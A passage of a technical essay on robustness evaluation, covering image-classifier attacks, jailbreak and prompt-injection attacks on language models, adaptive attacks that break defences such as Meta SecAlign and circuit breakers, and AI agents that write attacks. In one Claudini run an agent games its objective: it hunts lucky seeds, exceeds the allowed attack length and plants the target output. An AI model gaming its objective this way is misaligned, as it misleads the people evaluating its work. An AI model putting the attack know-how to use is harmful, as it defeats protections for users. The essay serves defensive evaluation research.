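If two of the three seeds scored the same, $m=32.46$ and $s=25.27$ imply a gap of 43.8 points between their score and the third, so two seeds scored about 47.1% and one about 3.3%. The equations also allow two seeds at 17.9% and one at 61.6%, but 61.6% would be 11 points above the average of the best method in the benchmark. Even if the two higher scores weren't equal, the lowest must have been between 3.3% and 3.7%, as long as no seed scored above 51%.

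The same calculation gives rough scores for the other attacks, assuming that the same seed is the outlier each time and that it had the higher clean accuracy, as is usual after a collapse.

| ELLE on CIFAR-10 (inferred) | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | Constraint relaxation | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two healthy seeds | 73% | 53% | 52% | 52% | 47% | 47% |
| Failed seed | 88% | 47% | 42% | 37% | 25% | 3% |

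The two collapsed runs that Pan measured directly show a similar pattern, with about 92.5% accuracy on clean images, 25% under PGD-50 and 7.5% under AutoAttack.

ELLE's average of 32.46% is therefore not close to the score of any of the three models. Someone who trained with ELLE once would probably get either about 47% robust accuracy or almost none, so a benchmark should publish the score of every seed.

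### A second strong test

Pan, Wu and colleagues introduced the constraint-relaxation attack in 2025 as an efficient way to evaluate robustness. For 20 of the 21 methods on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under this attack was within 0.17 points of that under AutoAttack. For ELLE, it was 7.3 points higher, and the seed inferred to have failed had 25% accuracy under the constraint-relaxation attack but 3% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 3.3 points higher than under AutoAttack for NuAT, another unstable method. However, the constraint-relaxation attack was stronger than AutoAttack against plain PGD training on CIFAR-100, lowering accuracy by a further 0.6 points.

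So two attacks can give nearly the same results on healthy models and still differ widely on a broken one. An evaluator who used only the constraint-relaxation attack would have noticed a problem with ELLE but underestimated its severity.

This also matters when deciding whether to drop parts of AutoAttack to save compute. Pan found that FAB and Square changed the results by at most 0.02 points on the models in that study. But nobody would have known in advance that on the model by Xiao and colleagues, Square alone was 12 points stronger than either version of APGD.

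Pan ranked 500 validation images by how well they survived AutoAttack and compared different models' rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.82 among 16 healthy models, while a collapsed model scored 0.386. Much of the agreement among healthy models reflects images that are hard even without an attack, since a ranking based on clean difficulty scored 0.79. An unusual ranking is still a reason to look more closely at a model.

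### Models that need a different version

AutoAttack's standard settings assume a deterministic model with usable gradients. Some defences add randomness, so the same image can get different answers on different runs, and a gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. FAB also stops very close to the decision boundary, where a little randomness can make the attack fail.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step, left out FAB, and let Square keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. All nine results they obtained this way were lower than the original ones, seven of them by more than 10 points. One defence fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. Running the standard AutoAttack, without these changes, on a randomised defence could give a much higher score.

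A defence with a step that has no usable derivative is even harder to evaluate. Three of the four attacks need gradients, so the result may depend entirely on Square. Square can expose gradient masking when it beats the gradient attacks, as it did on the model by Xiao and colleagues. On ordinary adversarially trained models, though, it is usually the weakest of the four. If it had been the only attack used on the model by Wong and colleagues, the model's robust accuracy would have looked ten percentage points too high.

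Even a model with no defence can have useless gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of ordinary classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. When they attacked one of the networks using APGD with cross-entropy, its accuracy rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, and was still 64.4% when the attack could replace the entire image. With a modified DLR loss, accuracy was zero at every budget they tried.

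The cause was rounding. For one filled bubble, the network's logits were 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of the wrong answer was about $e^{-97.8}$, or $3\times10^{-43}$, which the computer rounded to zero. That made both terms of the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero. A similar mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a wrong-answer probability of about $10^{-16}$ and a gradient that the attack could use. In another network, all 1,000 test bubbles produced a zero gradient on the first step of PGD. A random start can help, but Mahmood and colleagues point out that the gradient may still vanish later in the attack.

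The original DLR loss needs a third logit, so it doesn't work on this two-class task. Replacing the third logit with the second would make the denominator equal to the numerator for every correctly classified image, so the loss would always be −1. Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator. The resulting loss isn't protected against rescaling, but it was enough for these models. AutoAttack's targeted version of the DLR loss needs at least four classes, so evaluators can't use it unchanged here either.

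### Combining jailbreaks

For language models, the closest thing to a standard test is HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released in 2024. It provides harmful requests, attack implementations and a judge. This makes results easier to compare, but evaluators still choose which attacks and requests to use.

*MIXAT* applies AutoAttack's scoring rule to some of these attacks, counting a request as broken if at least one of seven tests succeeds. The tests are the plain request, persuasive rewrites, PAIR, TAP (which explores several lines of rewriting at once), AutoDAN, GCG and human-written jailbreaks. The results below all use the same 40 HarmBench requests, and the averages give each test equal weight.

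| Training method and model | Average over seven tests | Most successful test | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, Zephyr-7B | 21.1% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT, Zephyr-7B | 17.1% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| MixAT, Zephyr-7B | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Latent adversarial training, Llama-3-8B | 11.4% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| CAT, Qwen2.5-32B | 20.7% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| MixAT, Qwen2.5-32B | 1.4% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

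On Qwen2.5-32B, the seven attacks had an average success rate of 21%, but an attacker who can try all seven would break 82.5% of requests. The average is low because three of the attacks never succeeded, so it understates the risk from an attacker who uses PAIR, which succeeded on 65% of requests.

The combined rate is also quite noisy. When the *MIXAT* researchers generated five of the attacks three times against the same released CAT model, at least one succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of the requests. PAIR alone succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. An attacker could pool the three runs and break at least 70%, so a single run can greatly underestimate the danger. (Extra attacks also give the judge more chances to make a mistake.)

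Forty requests can miss rare failures too. The five tests other than GCG and the human-written jailbreaks never broke the MixAT version of Zephyr on the 40 requests, but on 240 requests, at least one of the five succeeded 6.7% of the time. These results are consistent, because with no successes in 40 independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is 7.2%. The larger test left out GCG because running it on all 240 requests would have taken six days of GPU time per model.

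### What is still missing for language models

AutoAttack's four attacks all search the same set of small changes to an image, so adding a fifth would make the search more thorough without changing what the score measures. Jailbreak attacks don't share a set like this, so adding one usually also enlarges the set of allowed inputs. Success rates combined across several attacks are comparable only if they come from the same attacks with the same limits on effort.

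Attacks on language models also lack a loss that reliably indicates success. A positive DLR loss means that the classifier is wrong, but GCG raises the probability of a fixed compliant opening, and a model can produce that opening and then refuse. Beyer and colleagues also point out that a model may look more robust than it is if its compliant answers naturally begin differently, because the attack has to force an unnatural wording. They doubt that a fully consistent loss is possible for models that generate text, but recommend optimising more directly for harmful answers.

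Existing attacks on language models also need careful setup. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable combinations of chat format, token filtering and numerical precision. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message, which gives the model general instructions before the user's request, but was 47% without one. On Llama-2-7B, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced GCG's success rate by 28%. AutoAttack avoids most such problems because an image classifier's input is just an array of numbers.

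The remaining obstacle is compute. For each image, AutoAttack needs at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 extra queries, and it can stop once one attack succeeds. GCG needs 256,000 forward passes per request, through a model that is usually hundreds of times larger. People can therefore run AutoAttack on 10,000 test images, while many language model evaluations use 40 requests.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) proposes Indirect Harmfulness Optimization as a standard attack. The method trains a language model to write jailbreaks, using a judge's ratings of the target's answers to decide which attempts were better. It needs only the target's outputs, so it can test a whole system, including any filters. It can work on one request at a time, or the trained attacker can write jailbreaks for new requests and new models without further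 training.

This deals with several of the problems at once. Optimising for the judge's ratings is closer to the real goal than optimising for a fixed opening, although the attacker may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. But it is still a single attack, and AutoAttack's history is a good reason not to rely on one. *SoK* (2026), a survey that compares many jailbreak attacks, gives average success rates of 66.60%, 61.35% and 57.65% for the three most effective ones. Some of the failures may have occurred because the models are harder to break. Finding out how many would require the survey's results for each request, scored by whether any of the attacks succeeded.

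## Attacks designed for the particular defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so a defence can pass by disrupting those attacks even though adversarial examples still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* describes an example. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, reads a classification from several layers of the network, and combines the layers' scores. On CIFAR-10 it kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 11 points more than the best method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, though the networks differed. An attack designed for this defence cut its accuracy to 11%.

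Researchers call an attack designed for a particular defence an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues define it as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works and respecting only the agreed limits, such as the perturbation budget. If the defender then changes the defence, the evaluation has to start again.

### Finding what blocks the attack

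The first step in an adaptive evaluation is to find the component the defence depends on. Here it was CrossMax, the rule that combines the layers' scores. It rescales them and then outputs, for each class, the third-highest score among the layers instead of the average. Most layers therefore have little direct influence on the output at any given moment, which probably explains why the gradient is a poor guide.

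The evaluators replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked this easier model, and tested the resulting images on the original defence. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, most of these images should have failed to fool the defence. Instead, accuracy fell from 54.0% to 32.6%.

The attacker also needs an objective that improves only when the attack gets closer to success, so the evaluators replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Because the defence adds random noise, they also averaged the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation.

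The last part is tuning, which continues until the attack stops improving.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further tuning and the new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

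Someone who had stopped before the final row would have reported a CIFAR-10 figure more than twice the lowest anyone has found. Two results suggest that little was left to gain. Averaging over more than 100 runs brought no consistent improvement, and a second team's attack, based on APGD, ended at 13.8% on CIFAR-10, which is about the same result given that there were only 100 test images.

Adaptive attacks can contain mistakes. The first version of this attack ran in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore be ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the bug. The evaluators now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

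### A seven-step training attack that was too weak

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, shows how a weak training attack can produce false robustness even when it takes several steps. The defence replaces each colour value $x$, between 0 and 1, with a list of $l$ zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

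With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns pixel values of 0.66 and 0.67 into the same code, six ones followed by four zeros. The derivative of the encoding is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD has no useful gradient to follow. The defence therefore came with its own attack for encoded images, and the network was trained on seven steps of it. Accuracy under that attack was 80% at a budget of about 8/255.

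Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's output. When computing the gradient, they replaced it with a ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

Rounding the ramp up to a whole number gives the original encoding. Its slope is 1 at every level that the colour value has passed and 0 at the others, so the attacker can use

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\approx\sum_{k\,<\,lx}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

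For a value of 0.66, this adds up the derivatives for the first six levels. The estimate is crude because it gives no weight to the seventh level, which would switch on next, but over many steps it was good enough to reduce accuracy from 80% to 30%. That is well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for the model by Mądry and colleagues, which has no encoding. Adding the encoding had made adversarial training worse, because the network had learned to resist an attack that was bad at finding adversarial examples.

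An attacker can get around many steps that have no usable derivative by computing the forward pass exactly and approximating the backward pass. For instance, if a defence cleans up the image before classifying it, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the cleaning left the image unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the claimed accuracy of two of the nine defences, and both used adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The other was cascade adversarial training, which needs less computation because it trains on single-step attacks and stored multi-step attacks on an earlier model. It kept only about 15% accuracy at half the usual perturbation size, where PGD training kept over 70%. But its creators had tested it with a strong attack and reported the low figure, so the robustness they claimed was not illusory.

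Two years later, adaptive evaluation had become standard, but people often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 of the defences they tested, which were recent, came from leading conferences and had each been evaluated with some attempt at an adaptive attack. They chose the 13 as instructive examples, so the result is weak evidence of what share of all defences would fail. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each needs tuning to its defence.

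### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same standard to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, typically using a fixed list of known attacks or a generic method such as GCG. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

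All their attacks repeat one loop: propose some text, score the result, select the best attempts and update the search. They ran it in four ways:

- **Gradients.** They used GCG, but only on one defence, because they consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model proposes a text, receives the target's answer and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per example, training shifts the attacker's weights towards whatever scored well.
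- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrites promising texts from a growing pool, and a second model rates each result from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries to the target.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The rating from 1 to 10 serves as the loss, because a simple record of success or failure would not distinguish a near miss from an attempt that was far from succeeding. In the reinforcement learning attacks, the attacker model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

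Three of the 12 defences work by training the model. A reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers, which change a model's activations on harmful text. Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% in embedding space, but the reinforcement learning attack used ordinary text. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, failed in every case tested. The attacks mostly worked by imitating messages from the system's operator.

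The third, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to separate trusted instructions from untrusted material. Its developers reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection test for AI agents that use tools such as email. Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

| Model | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success |
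|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The training removed six sevenths of the risk as measured by the fixed attack, but against the search it protected about three scenarios in 80 and made the attacker try somewhat longer.

Even this search succeeded on only 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, which covered several models and defences. People collectively succeeded on all 29. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could attempt a scenario while the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. Still, an evaluator who relied on the search alone would have counted nine breakable scenarios as safe.

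### How far the comparison with image models goes

Nasr and colleagues compare the three trained defences to image models trained on precomputed or weak perturbations, citing Wong and colleagues among others. They add that only training that optimises the attack inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness. The defences and the image models both score well against familiar attacks and poorly against new ones, but the comparison combines two different faults.

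FGSM training computes a new attack at every training step, and it collapses when the model's gradient becomes misleading. Meta SecAlign was trained on template attacks that its developers prepared in advance, so the model couldn't weaken them by changing its gradients. The likelier fault is that the templates covered too few of the ways to phrase an injection. They also didn't involve tools, which AgentDojo does. Testing with more PGD steps would expose a misleading gradient, but only new kinds of text can reveal gaps in what the templates covered.

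Whether robustness is real depends on whether the training attack keeps finding changes nearly as bad as the worst one allowed. Optimising over several steps inside the training loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Wong and colleagues got real robustness from one step with a random start, while models using thermometer encoding had false robustness despite training on seven-step attacks recomputed throughout.

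Circuit breakers fit the comparison worst. Nasr and colleagues group them with defences trained on attacks, although Zou and colleagues designed them to avoid such training.

The language model methods that most resemble PGD training are CAT and MixAT, which optimise an embedding attack for every batch. Neither was among the 12, so the results don't show that their robustness is illusory, though they are a good reason to check. MixAT's 15% on Zephyr-7B came from seven attacks, none of them designed for MixAT. An adaptive test could give an attacker model a description of MixAT's training, forbid the 40 persuasion strategies used there, and reward any harmful answer instead of the stored ones. With 800 queries per request, this would take far less compute than GCG.

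### Attacks written by AI agents

The 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks is now in doubt. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of 75 image defences and asked them to produce adversarial images. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half the original. Twenty-four of the defences were exercises that Google researchers had rewritten to be easy to read, and the other 51 were research code as its creators or others had published it.

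The agent had to get the defence running, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM to check whether the gradient was useful, and then extend the attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at the time, it completed these four steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively. Old software caused some of the failures, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a programming library. Other failures came in the main task of adaptive evaluation, adapting the attack to the defence. In one case, the agent supplied a made-up gradient that was the sum of the pixels. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

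A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* raised the best combined result to 37% of the research code and 87% of the exercises. These figures probably understate what an agent can do now, because they come from 2025 models and today's agents are much better programmers.

*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invent methods for attacking language models. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 published attacks with their results. It repeatedly wrote a new attack, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, and used the result to plan the next. Its task was to find inputs that make small models produce random token sequences. The best resulting method was then used to attack Meta SecAlign, a model the agent had never worked on, with full access to its weights. The goal was to make the model output one particular word instead of following the user's instruction.

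On the 70-billion-weight version, this succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best published attack, after an automatic search for good settings, managed 82%. That is a strong result for gradient attacks, which Nasr and colleagues had mostly set aside as unreliable a few months earlier. (The one-word goal is different from making an agent misuse its tools, so the 100% isn't comparable with their 96%.)

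*Claudini* presents this as an automated adaptive attack and proposes it as the minimum test for any new defence. That seems a sensible minimum. But the agent never studied Meta SecAlign or looked for the component that defence depends on. It built a better general optimiser, mostly by combining and tuning existing methods, and that was enough to break Meta SecAlign. A defence with a masking component such as CrossMax might withstand such an optimiser but still fail against an attacker who removes the component.

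*AutoRISE* (2026) gives its agent more information. The agent edits a program that writes jailbreaks, and keeps or undoes each edit according to the score. It also receives the success rate of each technique and the judges' reasons, which could help it discover why a particular defence works.

Agents also exploit flaws in the objective. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements, then searched for lucky random seeds and used longer attack texts than the rules permitted. In another, GPT-5.5 placed the desired output in the starting text. The resulting method had the lowest loss on the random sequences, but on Meta SecAlign it did worse than the tuned published attacks. Testing every method on new targets and a new model revealed this.

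### Attackers with unlimited compute

Nasr and colleagues deliberately allow attackers large compute budgets, though perhaps every defence would look useless against unlimited effort. They test whether a defence works, not how much compute it takes to break, so they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Athalye and colleagues took the same view in 2018, with good reason. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its creators had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

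Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that real attackers have finite budgets and will give up when an attack takes more resources than it is worth. On this view, a defence that greatly increases the resources an attack needs is useful even if it can't stop the attack, so evaluators should report success at stated budgets. But an estimate of those resources is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. On Qwen3-4B, safety training raised the computation that PAIR needed to break half the requests from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations, yet it also raised GCG's success rate within ten steps from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks, which they acknowledge would probably lower the apparent robustness.

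The two positions are compatible, because an evaluator can design the strongest attack available and then report how its success grows with effort. For Meta SecAlign, the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37, which is a real improvement but would deter almost no attackers.

The stated budget should also include what the attacker can observe. *AutoDojo* (2026) criticises an earlier search attack in which the attacker received the defence's internal scores, the agent's reasoning and advice from human experts. Such results show that a defence is breakable in principle, but an outsider who sees only the agent's actions may find it much harder to break.

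Some defences still look useful under strong attacks. The PGD-trained model by Mądry and colleagues kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, because the limit on perturbation size protected it however much compute the attacker used. Language models have no such limit on the input, but they also differ widely in how well they resist attacks. With up to 800 queries per scenario, the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded on 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, compared with 100% against Llama-3.3-70B. They expect that a larger query budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but haven't shown it.

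The newest success rates, from *AutoPI* (2026), are lower still. None of four adaptive attackers succeeded on more than 6.2% of prompt injection scenarios against Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The attackers and budgets differ from those of Nasr and colleagues, so weaker attacks could explain part of the gap. *AutoPI* recommends that evaluators also publish which kinds of injection their attacks tried, since a low success rate is weak evidence of robustness if the attacks tried only a few familiar techniques. Outsiders can't run a gradient attack like *Claudini*'s on Haiku 5.5, because its weights aren't public. An open competition with prizes, like the one in which entrants broke all 29 scenarios, would be a harder test.

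## Transferred and gradient-free attacks

A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, can also run any black-box attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. If a white-box attack fails on an image and a black-box attack with the same perturbation budget succeeds, the white-box attack has missed an adversarial example. An evaluator can make this comparison without understanding how the defence works, so it takes much less effort than designing an attack for that defence.

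Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between a model's true worst-case error and its error under an attack the model's obscurity to that attack. A second attack gives a lower limit on it:

$$\text{obscurity}\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{white-box attack fails and black-box attack succeeds on image } i]$$

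The comparison has to go image by image, because two attacks with the same average success rate may break different images.

### Attacks computed on other networks

The simplest black-box attack is a transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and applies them to the target. Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step attacks transfer less well than single-step ones. Since their adversarially trained ImageNet network resisted single-step attacks, they expected it to resist black-box attacks too.

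Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested this on the same network using the one-step attack it was trained on, which aims for the least likely class, with a budget of 16/256. The network's accuracy was 73.4% when they computed the attack on the network itself and 63.7% when they computed it on a different, undefended network, so the attack was more effective without access to the defended network's weights.

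The table compares this white-box attack with the strongest of 20 transferred attacks. The last two networks were also trained on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks, a method Tramèr and colleagues call ensemble adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box, one step | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| One-step attacks on itself | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
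| The same, plus attacks on two other networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus attacks on three other networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

On the ordinary network, the white-box attack was much stronger than the transferred attacks, as expected. After adversarial training, it was weaker. The training gave the network some real protection, since accuracy under the strongest transferred attack rose by about ten points, but accuracy under the white-box attack rose by 43 points, which overstates the protection.

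The network had also weakened the attack itself, so adversarial examples computed on it were less effective even against undefended networks. One undefended network kept 68.9% accuracy on these examples, compared with 60.8% on examples from an ordinary network of the same design.

Tramèr and colleagues repaired the white-box attack by using half the perturbation budget for a random step before computing the gradient, which reduced the trained network's accuracy to 35.2%. Two gradient steps without the random step left accuracy at 41.7%, so a random first step was more useful than one along the network's gradient at the original image.

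The last row of the table shows how a fragile model can pass the check. The white-box attack is stronger than every transferred attack, as it would be on a healthy model. But Tramèr and colleagues report that the attack with a random step worked about as well against the ensemble-trained networks as against the earlier network, whose accuracy it had reduced to 35.2%. Training on other networks' adversarial examples had mainly improved resistance to transferred attacks.

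### Choosing a substitute

A transfer attack works best when the substitute resembles the target. An attacker can train a substitute to imitate the target's answers, or use an existing network for the same task. Tramèr and colleagues computed their test attacks on networks that were not used in training, since a defence may resist only attacks computed on the substitutes it trained with. Attacking three substitutes at once worked no better than attacking them separately.

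A strong white-box attack can transfer poorly. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding a random step to FGSM made the attack much stronger when they had access to the weights but made it transfer less well, and plain FGSM transferred best. An evaluator should therefore include one-step attacks in transfer tests, even though they are too weak for most other purposes.

If a transfer attack fails, the evaluator learns very little about the model's robustness. The attack looks for inputs that fool the substitute, and more computation only makes it better at fooling the substitute. Uesato and colleagues point out that even a model with no real robustness can score anywhere between zero and its clean accuracy, depending on how similar the substitute is to the model.

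Uesato and colleagues' clearest example is a denoiser, a network that cleans up each image before it reaches the classifier. This defence won a 2017 competition after facing more than 100 black-box attacks. In their "white-box" test, its creators computed attacks on the classifier without the denoiser. The defence kept 75% accuracy under such an attack in Uesato and colleagues' replication. Because the denoiser is also differentiable, they could run PGD through both networks together, which reduced accuracy to zero.

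### Searching without gradients

A gradient-free attack searches on the target itself, so it doesn't depend on finding a good substitute. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a direction from the model's outputs. It draws random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, tries a small change of size $c$ along each vector and against it, and averages the results:

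$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+cv_i)-f(x-cv_i)}{2c}\,v_i$$

Here $f$ is the margin by which the correct class outscores the highest-scoring wrong class. The attack steps against $g$ to reduce this margin, clips the result to the budget and repeats. SPSA measures how $f$ changes over a finite distance, so small dips like the one that made PGD fail in the earlier example barely affect it.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to attack PixelDefend, which adjusts each image to look more like the training images before classifying it. The adjustment takes so many steps that the gradient vanishes during backpropagation. PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a transferred FGSM attack, the strongest attack in its original evaluation. SPSA reduced its accuracy to 10%.

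They also ran SPSA on a network trained with PGD, where they expected no masking. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for another multi-step defence, with 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. That SPSA attack used 40 steps with a batch size of 8,192, so each image it couldn't break took over 300,000 passes through the network.

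Square, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, needs far fewer queries. It starts by adding vertical stripes that change every colour value by the full budget, up or down. It then picks a square at a random position, randomly chooses the upper or lower limit of the budget for each colour channel, and moves every value in the square to that limit. It keeps the change if the margin shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

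In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tested a version of Square that limits the total length of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. They attacked the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against changes with a per-pixel limit. Gradient masking was already known to make PGD ineffective on this network when total length is limited. At a length limit of 2.0, the network kept 59.8% accuracy under PGD with 100 restarts and 16.7% after one run of Square.

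Three other gradient-free attacks in the same test left accuracies of 80.1%, 87.6% and 95.9%. An evaluator who had picked any of them would have seen PGD lower accuracy much further and found nothing wrong. A failed gradient-free search, like a failed transfer, is weak evidence of robustness.

### Undefended language models show the same sign

Someone who has a language model's weights can run PAIR as well as GCG, so the logic of the check still holds. If PAIR finds a jailbreak for a request and GCG doesn't, GCG has missed one. On a PGD-trained image classifier, PGD finds nearly everything that SPSA finds, so a large miss suggests that something is wrong with the model's gradients. But GCG misses many jailbreaks even on models that nobody has adversarially trained, so its misses are weaker evidence of a gradient problem.

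Nasr and colleagues distrust gradient attacks on language models because the space of possible prompts is vast and discrete and a small change of wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. They add that simple algorithms broke image defences far better than any person could, while skilled people still routinely beat automated attacks on language models. (Gradient attacks sometimes work very well. Against RPO, a defence that adds protective text to the prompt, their gradient attack succeeded on 96% of requests and their reinforcement learning attack on 98%.)

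In the *MIXAT* results reported earlier, PAIR beat GCG on all four undefended models, by 12.5 to 27.5 points. *HarmBench* (2024) tested many more models, all from 2023 or earlier. It gives GCG scores for 18 of them besides R2D2, and on ten of these, at least one attack that didn't use the target's gradients did better. Some of these margins are under a point, and the best of several attacks has an advantage over a single one. But on Orca 2 7B, whose developers didn't explicitly train it for safety, GCG succeeded on 46.0% of requests when it used the model's own gradients and on 60.1% when transferred from other models. In an image classifier, a transferred attack doing better than a direct one would suggest gradient masking.

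A transferred attack can beat a direct one even when neither uses gradients. TAP, which rewrites requests with a language model, succeeded on 36.4% of requests when it attacked GPT-4 Turbo directly. Prompts that TAP had written for other models succeeded on 58.5%, a difference that gradient masking can't explain.

The original inference still holds for embedding-space attacks with no limit on perturbation size, as long as they control enough positions in the prompt to reproduce the text attack. If a text attack succeeds where the embedding attack fails, the embedding attack needs fixing. This comparison would also have shown that the first test of circuit breakers was weak, since attacks using ordinary text later broke that defense completely.

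### Comparing the same attacks before and after training

If PAIR already beats GCG on the undefended model, its lead on the trained model may have nothing to do with the training. An evaluator can correct for this by running both attacks on the model before and after training, and calculating how much of each attack's success remains:

$$r=\frac{\text{success rate after training}}{\text{success rate before training}}$$

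If a defence works equally well against both attacks, their $r$ values are similar, even if one attack was stronger at the start. If $r$ is much lower for the gradient attack, the training has weakened that attack in particular.

In the image networks of Tramèr and colleagues, single-step training reduced the accuracy lost to the white-box attack to 10% of what it was without that training, but reduced the loss from the strongest transferred attack only to 64%.

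The attack settings have to be identical before and after training. *HarmBench* and *MIXAT* rank GCG and PAIR in opposite orders on ordinary Zephyr-7B. GCG scored 69.5% and PAIR 58.8% in *HarmBench*, while in *MIXAT* GCG scored 85.0% and PAIR 97.5%. Comparing a "before" score from one paper with an "after" score from the other could make the training appear to have almost any effect.

Both runs also need many requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between 41.7% and 58.3%, and $r$ combines the errors of two such rates.

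### R2D2 under PAIR

R2D2, which trains a language model against GCG strings, is a good test case because *HarmBench* ran the same attacks on it and on Zephyr-7B. Zephyr isn't quite the model before training. Both started from the same base model, Mistral 7B, and used similar training code, but Zephyr also went through a further stage of training on preferences. These are the success rates over all 400 text requests:

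| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | Share remaining ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 8% |
| GCG, transferred | 61.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 23% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 21% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 82% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 91% |
| TAP, transferred | 69.3% | 54.3% | 78% |

R2D2 cut GCG's success rate by over nine tenths and PAIR's by less than a fifth. On *HarmBench*'s 200 standard requests, which need no extra context and don't ask for copyrighted text, GCG succeeded on none and PAIR on 57.5%.

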